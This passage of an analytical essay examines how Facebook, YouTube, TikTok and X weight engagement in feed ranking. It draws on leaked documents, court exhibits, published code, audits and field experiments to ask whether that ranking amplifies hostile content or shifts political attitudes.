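Studies that pay one person to leave an app measure the value of using it, which is high if being left out is unpleasant. Subtracting one line from the other gives the cost of being left out. For TikTok, this averages $79, the sum of $55 and $24. Among users who wished the app did not exist, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram said they kept using it mainly for fear of missing out.

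Only 5% of the students said they would prefer a world without navigation and map apps, so they weren't simply hostile to popular apps. But their answers about social media aren't fully consistent. The dollar amounts suggest that TikTok is the worse trap, yet only 33% of its users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of Instagram users. Bursztyn and colleagues ran the TikTok survey first and clarified some of the instructions before the Instagram one, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Older adults, who have fewer friends on the same few apps, might also answer differently.

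The experiment undermines the inference that people must be glad an app exists because they would want money to leave it, but it provides little evidence about ranking. People who quit Instagram would also be left out if it showed friends' posts in chronological order, and they might mind more, since the feed would contain more about their friends. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend restricting the design and algorithm features that make people afraid of being left out, but their experiment didn't vary any of those features.

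How much people value the alternatives also depends on what others do. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which people valued other social apps substantially more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok at once than if only they left. This also weakens the argument from retention, because a student who opens TikTok every day appears in the company's figures as a loyal user even if she would pay to have it gone from campus.

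## What company records show about ranking goals

Leaked memos, court exhibits and published code show which measures the largest platforms have used to judge their feeds, and how much their staff knew about the side effects. Facebook's records are the most complete.

### Meaningful social interactions

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell throughout 2017. People had been posting less about their own lives for years despite the company's attempts to stop the decline, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Hagey and Horwitz described these worries in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, using documents that Frances Haugen had copied. The Wall Street Journal published the article in September 2021 as part of its Facebook Files series. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that Facebook's teams never worked out why activity had fallen, though they suspected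 that video and other professional material was part of the problem.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to poorer well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and presented the change as a sacrifice. In an internal training video, an employee gave an ethical reason and also a commercial one, saying that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

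Facebook called its new measure meaningful social interactions, or MSI, and awarded points for what people did with a post.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Managers used the total to judge how well the feed was doing, and engineers ranked posts to raise it.

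The BuzzFeed article about what white people are "guilty of saying" drew 16,000 comments. If just a tenth of them counted as significant, those comments earned 48,000 points before any multipliers, the same as 48,000 likes. In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to a Facebook official that divisive posts like this one were spreading while news videos and articles about animals and self-care struggled. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year.

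Political parties complained too. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties told the company that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

The complaints came from countries with very different politics, although a party may prefer to blame a formula for its own nastiness, and Spain was also in a bitter dispute over Catalan independence. An A/B test would miss the effect they describe. If a party writes angrier posts because of the ranking, users in both halves of the test can see them.

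Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion from their own figures. They blamed the heavy weight that ranking gave to reshares, and noted that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts.

Still, the change achieved much of what the company wanted. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly, and in tests during August 2018 the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. Yet many people Facebook surveyed that summer thought their feeds had got worse. Critics who equate engagement with time spent have trouble explaining this episode, because Facebook gave up some of that time in exchange for activity and daily users.

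### The dispute over downstream MSI

In 2019 and 2020 the company's integrity team, whose job was to make content more trustworthy, focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI". This part raised a post's score if the model predicted that people would comment on the post or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares.

Suppose, for example, that a user has a 20% chance of liking a cousin's holiday photograph and a 2% chance of resharing an alarming story about a vaccine. Each reshare of the story leads, on average, to three significant comments further down the chain. The possible like adds 0.2 points to the photograph's score, and the possible comments add 1.8 points to the story's. The story therefore ranks well above the photograph, mostly because of what strangers are likely to write under it.

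In early tests, reducing downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions) for civic and health posts reduced the spread of falsehoods, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then proposed extending it to other subjects. She later wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but doubted it could be applied broadly, and that the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

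Stepanov's memo is a second-hand account of one meeting, but it is the most direct evidence in the Facebook Files about how executives weighed engagement against harm. Zuckerberg made the fix conditional on its effect on the metric, which it was bound to reduce because downstream comments and shares counted as interactions.

In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, an engineering executive, said the company now thought the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. The integrity team had been making that argument for more than two years. The company's spokesman denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions, but the data scientists had claimed less than that.

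### The angry reaction

Nieman Lab (2021) summarised a Washington Post investigation based on the same documents. From 2017, Facebook's ranking algorithm gave "love", "sad", "wow" and "angry" reactions five times the weight of a like, on the theory that choosing an emoji took more effort and indicated a stronger feeling. One employee asked whether this would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

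Facebook could demote a post that its software flagged as bad, for instance by halving its score. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed, so the demotion had no effect on the posts that had spread furthest.

According to the Post, the company lowered the weight in stages. It cut a reaction's weight to that of four likes in 2018 and one and a half in 2020, then set the angry reaction's weight to zero that September. Data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, and were just as active on Facebook. Facebook spokeswoman Dani Lever told the Post that the company was still working to understand which content gave people bad experiences so that it could reduce its spread, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

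If activity really didn't change, Facebook had put up with this weight's side effects for three years for no gain, which looks more like neglect than greed. Somebody chose a plausible number, it became part of a large system, and the staff who doubted it had to prove their case before anybody would change it.

### The work on divisiveness that Facebook shelved

Some of these arguments were public before the Facebook Files. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) quoted a 2018 presentation in which staff told senior executives that "our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". In 2016, a Facebook researcher had found extremist content in more than a third of the large German political groups on the site. She also calculated that 64% of people who joined extremist groups did so through Facebook's recommendation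 tools.

To tell whether the tools favoured extremist groups, we would need to compare that 64% with their share of joins to other kinds of groups. If they also accounted for 64% of people joining gardening groups, they weren't favouring extremists, although Facebook was still finding members for extremist groups. The researcher concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem".

During 2017 and 2018 a task force called Common Ground looked for remedies. It chose to focus on how people vilify their opponents rather than try to change anyone's opinions. It considered suggesting a wider range of groups to each user, and letting the moderators of, say, a parenting group move a fight about vaccinations into a temporary subgroup. The team warned that some of its proposals were "antigrowth" and would require the company to take a moral stance.

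Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system before joining Facebook, tried to reduce the influence of Facebook's most active users. Somebody who reacted to 1,500 posts affected the ranking far more than somebody who reacted to 15, and the most active accounts were much more partisan than average. Some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested they were bots or were run by people working in shifts. His proposal, "Sparing Sharing", would have reduced the spread of posts that these accounts disproportionately favoured. This would have directly addressed the problem in Germano and colleagues' model, where the people who react most determine what everyone else sees.

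Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of policy, objected. According to people who heard him, he asked what would happen to a troop of Girl Scouts who became super-sharers to sell cookies. Kaplan later said he didn't remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and approved the proposal with its weight cut by 80%. Uribe left within the year.

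Engagement was only one reason for this resistance. Kaplan thought efforts to make conversation more civil were "paternalistic". Even a rule against clickbait affected conservatives more, because the far right in the United States had more accounts and publishers than the far left, and Facebook was already facing accusations of bias against conservatives. Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set up the approval process, said there were reasonable fears that engineers would let their politics influence the platform. Fear of Congress might have led Facebook to reject some of these ideas even if it had not cared about revenue.

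Executives did allow some changes. Facebook began to promote news stories that drew engagement from a broad range of users, and it penalised publishers that repeatedly shared false news. But Common Ground disbanded, and in September 2018 managers told the News Feed team that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value".

The people who leaked these documents were mostly troubled by what they had seen, and journalists then chose the most striking passages. Many of the memos come from integrity staff, whose job was to look for faults in the product. Advertising or growth teams may have written equally careful papers that reached the opposite conclusion. This selection makes it hard to say how often Facebook put engagement first. It matters less for particular facts, such as the thirty points for a comment. Facebook's spokespeople disputed the conclusions of the two Journal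 articles in their replies but did not call any of the documents false.

### YouTube's billion hours and TikTok's formula

YouTube also found that its first target was a bad one. When Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, engineers had told a machine-learning system to maximise clicks, and views rose sharply, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Then the team noticed that people were hopping from video to video without finishing them. In 2012 the company switched to watch time and told its video makers that it would now favour videos people watched over those they clicked on and abandoned. It summed up the effect as "less clicking, more watching" when it extended the change to search results later that year.

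In 2013 YouTube set what it called a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, Dinzeo (2026) reported in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*. YouTube also used such metrics to decide how to pay its staff, according to Fortune (2019), and critics inside and outside the company said that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. By April 2019 YouTube was working on a replacement called "quality watch time", but hadn't settled how to calculate it. Two years later Goodrow described "valued watchtime", the version based on viewers' ratings.

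So YouTube corrected its target twice when the results looked bad, but the first correction took about a year and the second about seven. A clickbait thumbnail annoys viewers within seconds, which shows up in the data when they leave, but a conspiracy video that someone watches to the end looks like a success until the company measures something besides how long people watch.

TikTok's formula became public in December 2021, when Ben Smith of the New York Times obtained a document that its engineers had written for non-technical colleagues. The simplified version has four terms:

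score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P is a predicted probability, E(playtime) is the expected viewing time, and each V is the value TikTok assigns to the action. This is the usual weighted sum with viewing time added. The engineers named retention and time spent as the measures the company was trying to increase, with more daily users as the ultimate aim. They didn't list the values, so an outsider can't tell from the formula whether a minute of viewing counts for more than a comment.

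### Time-spent goals in court

In 2026, several trials over young people's use of social media revealed more about these goals. Zuckerberg had told Congress that he did not give Instagram's team goals for increasing the time people spent on it. At a trial in Los Angeles in February, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, presented internal documents that seemed to contradict him, Education Week (2026) reported. One was a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of raising time spent by 12% the following year, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). He replied that the company no longer had such goals. In a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, quoted by Fortune (2026), he agreed that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" but said the company had focused on other metrics since sometime in 2017.

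The MSI documents support Zuckerberg's date, at least for Facebook, because the company kept the 2018 change even though it reduced time spent. Instagram's later records fit his account less well. Lanier showed jurors "milestones" in which daily use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people found the platform valuable.

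Any company that sells advertising needs to predict how long people will look at it, so a forecast isn't in itself an instruction to staff. Whether the milestones worked as goals depends on what happened to teams that missed them. Meta's reports to investors show that it still measures how much time people spend on its services.

Other exhibits concerned children. At a federal trial in Oakland in August, lawyers for the states produced a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. They also showed an internal study of long-term retention among children of about 10 to 12, which found that the younger people started using the app, the better. Meta's lawyer pointed to the time-management tools the company introduced in 2018 and the restricted teen accounts that followed in 2024. Meta's settlement with the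 states, which PBS News reported on 26 August, ended the trial before the judge could rule on any of this.

In Los Angeles, Lanier had produced a similar document from 2020, which showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. He also showed goals for increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which has a minimum age of 13. According to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context of an email from more than ten years ago.

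These retention studies also weaken the argument that a company has to serve its users well to keep them. An 11-year-old who keeps returning out of habit has a very high retention score, and the score doesn't show whether the reason is habit or satisfaction.

Goodrow testified at the same Los Angeles trial that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time," according to the newspaper Dawn, and defended the billion-hour goal as a measure of how much people valued the site. His statement may well be true of YouTube's current ranker, which also uses satisfaction ratings, but it isn't true of the years from 2012 to 2016, when the company said it was choosing suggestions to increase viewing time and had set a target for the total.

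Lawyers pick the most damaging lines from millions of pages, so the exhibits need as much care as the leaks. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* reported that Lanier showed jurors an insider's view of the algorithm as "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way". The insider was presumably exasperated, and the claim can't be literally true, because the company was also demoting clickbait and false news even though this somewhat reduced short-term activity. Goals stated with numbers and dates are better evidence, because staff wrote them to plan their work.

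### The weights in X's code

X is the only one of these companies to have published its ranking code, first in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter. CSMaP, a New York University research centre on social media and politics, noted that the release lacked the data, the trained model and many key settings. But a file published with the code listed the weights for the main actions, and PostEverywhere, a company that sells scheduling software, has reproduced the negative ones. The January 2026 release left the weights out. A much larger release that August restored them, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, and Social Media Today listed the main values.

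| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 27 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then answers | 75 | not listed |
| Following the author | not listed | 4 |
| Copying the link to share it | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43 |
| Muting the author | −74 | −59 |
| Blocking the author | −74 | −31 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

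In 2023 Twitter's formula counted a reply for as much as 54 likes, favouring comments even more than Facebook's had. By August 2026 a reply counted for 10 likes. The penalties had also shrunk, but by less. Under the earlier formula, a post gained from provoking people as long as the predicted chance of a reply was at least 2.7 times that of a "not interested" response, and under the later one it had to be at least 8.6 times.

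A Knight First Amendment Institute analysis of the 2023 code describes the large negative weights as welcome, because they let people improve their own feeds by indicating what they don't want. The weights give less protection against quarrels, because X calculates the score separately for each user. Somebody who enjoys a fight and never presses "not interested" can keep seeing posts that other people would mute.

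The size of a weight can also mislead readers about how much an action affects a post's score, because the ranker multiplies the weight by a prediction. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent guide to the August code, X adds only 0.004 points for each second that it expects the user to spend looking at a post. If the model predicts a 1% chance of a like and six seconds of viewing, the like adds 0.005 to the score and the viewing time adds 0.024, nearly five times as much. A one-in-two-thousand chance of "not interested" would take away almost all of that.

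X keeps adjusting these numbers. Mick, a user who studies every release, found in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December 2026 the value of a like had risen to 0.708 and the penalty for "not interested" had grown in four steps to −55.72. He also found new labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's notes in the code, a post labelled for reply-baiting gets no credit for predicted replies, but the public version lacks the last switch that would confirm this. X has also built, but not turned on, a feature that would cut the scores of posts from strangers by 70% if those posts draw more than seven reposts for every hundred likes, a pattern X labels "negativity" in the code. These changes suggest that X's engineers have recognised much the same side effect that Facebook's data scientists reported in 2018, and have so far acted on only part of it.

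Even complete code would leave out what the model has learned. A researcher quoted by the Leibniz Institute for Media Research argued that Elon Musk, X's owner, doesn't need to have his political views written into the program, because a model trained on reactions will learn by itself that anger keeps people on the platform. Nobody can confirm that prediction about what the feed shows by reading a list of weights.

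X may soon change its ranking goal again. In October 2026 Musk said the company was developing models to predict more accurately how long people will view a post and whether they will read it to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). X has not explained how much weight these predictions will have relative to replies and shares.

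## Whether engagement ranking shows people more hostile content

Researchers can't tell from X's published weights how angry an X feed is. The model might predict replies mostly to jokes and questions, or users might get angry posts because they follow angry people. To find out what the ranker adds, researchers run audits, in which they collect real feeds and compare them with what the same people would have seen without the ranker.

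### Comparing a feed with a baseline

An audit needs to compare the engagement-ranked feed with a baseline, usually a reverse-chronological feed. Both feeds depend on whom the user follows, so if the ranked feed shows angrier posts, the user's choice of accounts can't fully explain the difference.

Twitter once ran such a comparison on a huge scale. When it introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old chronological feed. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a sample of users who had ranked feeds. The groups contained about 11.6 million and 46.5 million users respectively, according to The Conversation. The comparison measured amplification, or how much more of some content a ranker shows than the baseline would:

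amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the posts ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw them − 1) × 100%

If 3% of users with ranked feeds saw a party's posts and 2% of those with chronological feeds did, the amplification is 50%.

Huszár and colleagues applied this measure to posts by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking extended the reach of every major party, and in six of the countries it amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. But amplification of individual politicians did not differ significantly by party. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each user only once, so it grows more when its politicians gain different audiences.

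Parties of the far left and far right generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country. This is evidence against the idea that ranking always favours extremes, but it is weak evidence about hostility, because the team classified posts by the author's party and a moderate politician can write a hostile post. The chronological group also saw posts that people with ranked feeds had shared. Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the groups look more alike and led them to underestimate the effect of ranking.

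### What Twitter's ranker chose in February 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users to rate posts from their own feeds. In February 2023 they paid 806 American users to install a browser extension that hid the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed while copying them. The team also fetched the ten newest posts for the same person's chronological feed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order and judged which emotions each author was expressing, how the post made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it. For political posts, they also judged the author's leaning and whether the author was attacking the other side.

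Posts in ranked feeds expressed more anger than those in chronological feeds (by 0.47 standard deviations, or SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and contained more out-group animosity, which is hostility towards people on the other political side (0.24 SD). An effect of 0.47 SD means that ranking raised anger by 0.47 times the typical distance between one participant's chronological feed and the average chronological feed. Posts in ranked feeds also expressed more sadness and anxiety, by a little over 0.2 SD, but about the same amount of happiness. Ranked posts made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD.

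In a supplement, Milli and colleagues give the percentages behind some of these effects.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| All posts: author expresses some anger | 18% | 26% |
| Political posts: author expresses some anger | 52% | 62% |
| Political posts: author is hostile to the other side | 37% | 44% |
| All posts: reader does not want posts like it | 13% | 13% |
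| Political posts: reader does not want posts like it | 16% | 22% |

The two feeds contained about the same number of political posts, but the ones the ranker chose were angrier. Even so, about three-quarters of all the posts it chose expressed no anger. The average anger rating rose from about 0.35 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely").

The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. Their politics may have affected which posts they considered hostile. The team found the same pattern when it had GPT-4, a language model, rate the text of the posts instead.

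### What the readers wanted instead

Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked posts: they wanted more posts like 65% of them, compared with 63% of the chronological ones. For political posts, the figures were 56% for ranked and 60% for chronological. Only the political results support the argument that engagement ranking selects posts people react to rather than posts they want, and the support is limited because people still wanted more than half of the ranked political posts.

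Milli and colleagues then simulated feeds based on stated preferences by keeping the ten posts each person most wanted out of the twenty or so they had rated. The posts in these feeds were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's ranked feeds, and contained less hostility toward out-groups.

However, nearly all of the reduction in animosity came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. The simulated feeds were also less partisan mainly because they contained fewer posts from the other side. By contrast, Twitter's ranker had doubled the share of right-leaning posts among the political posts that left-leaning users saw, from 8% to 16%. Ranking posts by what people say they want may therefore give them a more pleasant feed that challenges them less.

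The twenty posts may have offered few alternatives, because Twitter's ranker had chosen about half of them and there may have been few civil posts from opponents. Many posts also tied, because readers could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no". When the team used out-group animosity instead of chance to break ties, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more posts from their own side.

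### The choice of baseline

A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, so it isn't neutral. In the data from Milli and colleagues, the news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and only 14 times in the ranked ones. The New York Times appeared 529 times in the chronological feeds and 135 times in the ranked ones. News headlines are rarely angry, so some of the extra anger in the ranked feeds may have come from replacing headlines with individuals' opinions. The ranked feeds also took 43% of their posts from accounts the reader didn't follow, compared with 31% in the chronological feeds, where such posts presumably arrived through reposts.

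Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, used a baseline that avoids both problems. They recorded the feeds of French volunteers (463 in the main sample) and, leaving out reposts and posts from accounts the volunteers didn't follow, compared the posts displayed with a large collection of everything the followed accounts had published. A frequent poster therefore counted in the baseline only in proportion to its output, and could not push everyone else out of the first ten places.

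Software classified about 2.2% of the followed accounts' posts as toxic, meaning they contained insults, threats or obscenities. The proportion in the feeds was 49% higher, or about one post in 30 rather than one in 45. In an earlier month, with 101 participants, the difference was 32%. Across Twitter, toxic posts drew more than twice as many likes and replies per view as other posts, which could explain why a ranker trained on engagement selected them.

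The volunteers had heard about the project through the press or online ads, so they may not be typical users. But the results agree with the American ones, even though the two teams used different baselines and different definitions of hostility. The choice of baseline affects the size of the estimate but is unlikely to have created the effect.

Both baselines start from the accounts a user already follows, but people often discover accounts because a ranker has shown them. Authors also learn what spreads, as did the Polish party that complained to Facebook about its own increasingly negative posts. A chronological feed therefore contains some of the ranker's past influence, which an audit counts as the user's or the author's choice. If ranking had made everyone on a platform write angrily, an audit might find no difference between the feeds.

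### Reactions from a minority

A ranker can favour posts that most readers wouldn't choose, because it learns from the people who react. Germano and colleagues used a mathematical model to show how this could happen. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues tested the idea with people on a website built for the purpose. Participants saw ten articles about the same event, labelled by political leaning, and clicked on one. They then said whether they would like or share it on social media.

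In the first experiment, 432 people saw the articles in random order. Those with strongly left or right views said they would like or share what they had read about half the time, compared with 30–40% for everyone else. Moving an article up one place made people about 9% more likely to click on it.

For each topic, the second experiment randomly assigned 1,534 people to one of two rules for ranking articles. The lists changed as each new participant responded. Under the first rule, everyone saw the same list, and each click gave an article one point. Under the second, a like or share added another 100 points, and people on the left, in the centre and on the right had separate lists shaped only by their own group. The second rule increased left- and right-leaning participants' clicks on the most extreme articles from their own side by about 20% and reduced their clicks on centrist articles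 by roughly 15–20%. Clicks by people in the centre did not change significantly.

When only clicks counted, centrist articles ranked near the top, in second or third place on average. So ranking by popularity doesn't inevitably favour extremes. The result depends on which actions earn points and whose actions count. The experiment changed both features at once, so it can't separate their effects. In simulations, each feature alone increased extreme and polarised reading, and personalisation had the larger effect. A reward of 100 points is also very high. "Extreme" referred to the slant of the news outlet, so an "extreme" article could be polite.

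When people on X argue with posts they dislike, they may also lead the ranker to show them more of those posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024 for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). They used a language model to identify which of 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring, each post expressed. Posts from followed accounts tended to express the values that users said they held, with an average correlation of 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the values that the ranker amplified had a slight negative correlation with the users' own (−0.15), and the mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

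People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies did not. Democrats tended to reply to posts expressing values they didn't share. Epstein and colleagues suggest that when a Democrat argues with such a post, it leads the ranker to show them more like it. This is plausible, given how heavily X has weighted replies, but they haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch. The data on users' own reactions are also thin, with 961 labelled actions by 149 people, and replies made up less than 7% of engagement.

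### Misinformation and the scoring formula

Hostile posts and false posts overlap, but a ranker may treat them differently. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt X's 2023 ranker using posts about the 2024 American election. They labelled each post by the reputation of the website it linked to, not by whether its claims were true, so only about 2% of the 40 million posts in the collection got a label.

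On X itself, original posts linking to low-credibility sites received on average only about a third as many views as those linking to reliable news outlets, so the title's premise that misinformation spreads faster doesn't describe overall exposure in these data. The narrower claim is that X's formula gives posts linking to low-credibility sites more exposure than a different formula would.

Li and Gao blame the way the formula adds up predicted actions, which lets enough likes and reposts make up for a lack of replies. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the replies, reposts and quotations on low-credibility posts, compared with 46% on reliable ones. They then simulated the spread of 2,500 posts of each type and tested a rule that lowered a post's score unless the model predicted enough replies and quotations. The rule cut the low-credibility posts' share of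 exposure by 3% to 8%, depending on how strict it was.

Changing the weights usually didn't help. Li and Gao tried 2,083 combinations, and about three-quarters of them shifted exposure towards low-credibility posts. X's own cut in the reply weight made no significant difference in the simulation. (They give the 2023 weight as 13.5, or 27 likes, which is half the figure in some other accounts.)

The simulation compared scoring formulas with one another, not with a chronological feed, so it can't show whether X's ranker gives misinformation more exposure than it would get without ranking. The simulated ranker also used information about the post and its author but none about the individual reader, whereas X's ranker relies heavily on each reader's history.

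Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought because it takes more effort than a like. But toxic posts on Twitter drew more than twice the usual number of replies per view, and Epstein and colleagues found that people sometimes reply to posts that clash with their values. A ranking rule that required predicted replies might reduce the reach of unreliable websites while helping people who start arguments.

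### From the ranker to the profit motive

None of these studies measured revenue. The audits show that Twitter's ranker selected more hostile posts than a chronological feed would have, but blaming the profit motive requires evidence that the company chose its formula to make money. Claiming that hostility itself is profitable also requires evidence that hostile posts bring in more revenue than the posts they displace. The website that D'Ignazi and colleagues built sold no advertising, yet its rankings moved towards the extremes when likes and shares counted heavily and each side had its own list.

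A more modest version of the criticism fits the evidence better. Advertising gives a company a reason to rank posts by engagement. This ranking favours angry posts because they draw reactions, even if nobody at the company wants to promote them. The company may also be slow to correct a side effect that doesn't reduce its income, as Facebook was with the angry reaction.

Owners can also have motives other than profit. Elon Musk's posts appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds that Milli and colleagues collected, about 8% of all places, compared with 151 times in the chronological feeds. No other account had a comparable increase. During the study, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's posts, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of the effect the audit measured came from the owner's wish for an audience, which has no obvious connection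 with advertising revenue.

The two audits that measured hostility also cover only one platform, X, in early 2023. X has since replaced its ranking model and reduced the weight of replies, so the audits' figures may no longer apply. The feeds that Epstein and colleagues collected suggest that X's ranking still didn't match users' values in late 2024, but their study didn't measure hostility.

Facebook's internal findings about the angry reaction are consistent with the Twitter audits. But in the YouTube experiment with automated accounts, the recommended videos were less partisan than the ones people had chosen. This may be partly because YouTube's ranker relies more on viewing time and satisfaction ratings than on replies.

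The effect of ranking by stated preferences may also vary. Milli and colleagues contrast their simulated feed with a Facebook study by Amanda Agan and others, who defined a user's own group by race or religion instead of politics. In that study, engagement-based ranking showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preferences did.

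## Whether ranked feeds change political attitudes or feed violence

A feed can show people more anger without making them angrier at their political opponents. To find out whether it makes them angrier, researchers have to change some users' feeds, leave others alone, and ask both groups about politics weeks later. The largest experiments of this kind took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election.

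### Changing Facebook feeds during the 2020 election

Meta ran the experiments with 17 academics, whom it did not pay, and agreed that it could not block publication. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) quotes Michael Wagner, an academic who observed the project as its rapporteur. Wagner called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

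The team tested three changes over about three months. In the first study, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave people a reverse-chronological feed. The study had around 40,000 volunteers from the two platforms, according to *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). The second study hid all reshared posts. Meta advertised it to 14.6 million Facebook users, and 1.3% of them agreed to take part. In the third, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ranked all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning lower in the feed. That study had 23,377 participants.

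| On Facebook | Normal feed | Chronological feed | No reshares | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Posts from sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | (baseline) | up by over two-thirds | down | down |
| Time spent | (baseline) | about 20% less | about 5% less | no significant change |

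None of the changes had a measurable effect on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. People's positions on issues did not become measurably more or less extreme. The chronological feed made no detectable difference to voter turnout or to what people knew about the election.

One reason may be that the experiments changed little of the content likely to affect political attitudes. The chronological feed cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half, which fits the audits that found more hostility in Twitter's ranked feed. But uncivil posts were only 3.15% of what Nyhan and colleagues' comparison group saw, so halving that share would remove about 1.5 posts in every 100. Political posts of any kind made up about 7% of the median user's feed. Nyhan and colleagues add that most Americans get only a small part of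 their information from Facebook, and that few people change their minds in the last weeks of a bitter campaign.

The null results are fairly precise, though. In the like-minded experiment, the team could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on each of its eight main measures of attitudes, and most of the estimates were within 0.03 of zero. The team also found no effects among people who started with unusually one-sided feeds.

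The project's newest paper, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), makes it harder to argue that the changes were too weak. It reports an experiment that removed about 70% of the content people saw from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation. Even participants who had seen a lot of such content before showed no measurable change in attitudes or beliefs. These heavy consumers are the group Budak and colleagues wanted platforms to watch, so the result counts against the idea that the average hid a large effect on them, at least over a few months.

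The participants in all of these experiments had used Facebook for years. If ranking had already changed their opinions, three months of a different feed might not change them back. Their friends, newspapers and political parties also kept writing for an audience with ranked feeds.

### The emergency changes of November 2020

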